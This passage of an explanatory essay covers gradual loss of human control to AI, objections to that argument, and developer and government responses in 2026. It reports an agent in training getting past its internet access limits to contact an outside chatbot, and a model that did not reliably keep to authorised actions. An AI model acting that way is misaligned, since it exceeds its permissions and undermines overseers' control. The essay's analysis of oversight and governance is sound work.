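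*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a separate kind of risk because no single agent or event causes it. Making each AI system obedient therefore wouldn't prevent it. The bank's AI does what the bank wants, and the problem comes from what thousands of banks and other employers do together. According to the paper, much of managing the risk would involve controlling how AI enters society and making sure people can meet their basic needs.

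*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is a real weakness, because mass unemployment could lead to strikes, bans or a collapse in the spending that pays for new data centres, and any of these could halt the process while people still had the power to change course. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adopt technology slowly, that would probably also give people time to react.

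Another objection is that people can hand over a decision without losing control of it. Pilots, for example, let autopilots fly planes and can take over again. If only a few owners kept that ability, the result would be a dictatorship or an oligarchy rather than rule by machines. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for close oversight, so even the owners might not understand what they were approving.

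Their argument would be more convincing with evidence that people can no longer take back decisions they have handed to AI. Hospitals and banks could test this by turning off their AI systems for a day, with precautions in place, to see whether staff can still do the work. They could also record how often staff overrule the AI and whether they are right to. If staff never overruled a system that was sometimes wrong, their formal right to do so would give them little control.

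Mathematics may be an early example of decisions passing to machines. Infobae reported that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October release, and suggested that the model had come up with them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, machines are already starting to choose what to work on, which people often describe as the human part of research.

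### What developers and governments did in 2026

OpenAI responded to the summer's events by stopping some of its work. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in training got past the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to the actions the company had authorised.

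These pauses show that a company can still stop, even at considerable cost. But OpenAI decided when to stop and will decide when it is safe to continue, so outsiders have to trust its judgment.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company would be more likely to notice trouble early, which would raise *p* in the surgeon example. They can do little about *L* unless someone has the power to act on what they find.

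The White House accord of 29 September has the same gap. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for AI safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that broke it would mainly risk its reputation. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

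Other proposals would be binding. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, and the bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Nearly all of these measures deal with what happens inside AI companies or with the most capable systems. They would do little to stop the bank in the loan example from replacing all its loan officers with a cheap, obedient and thoroughly audited AI.
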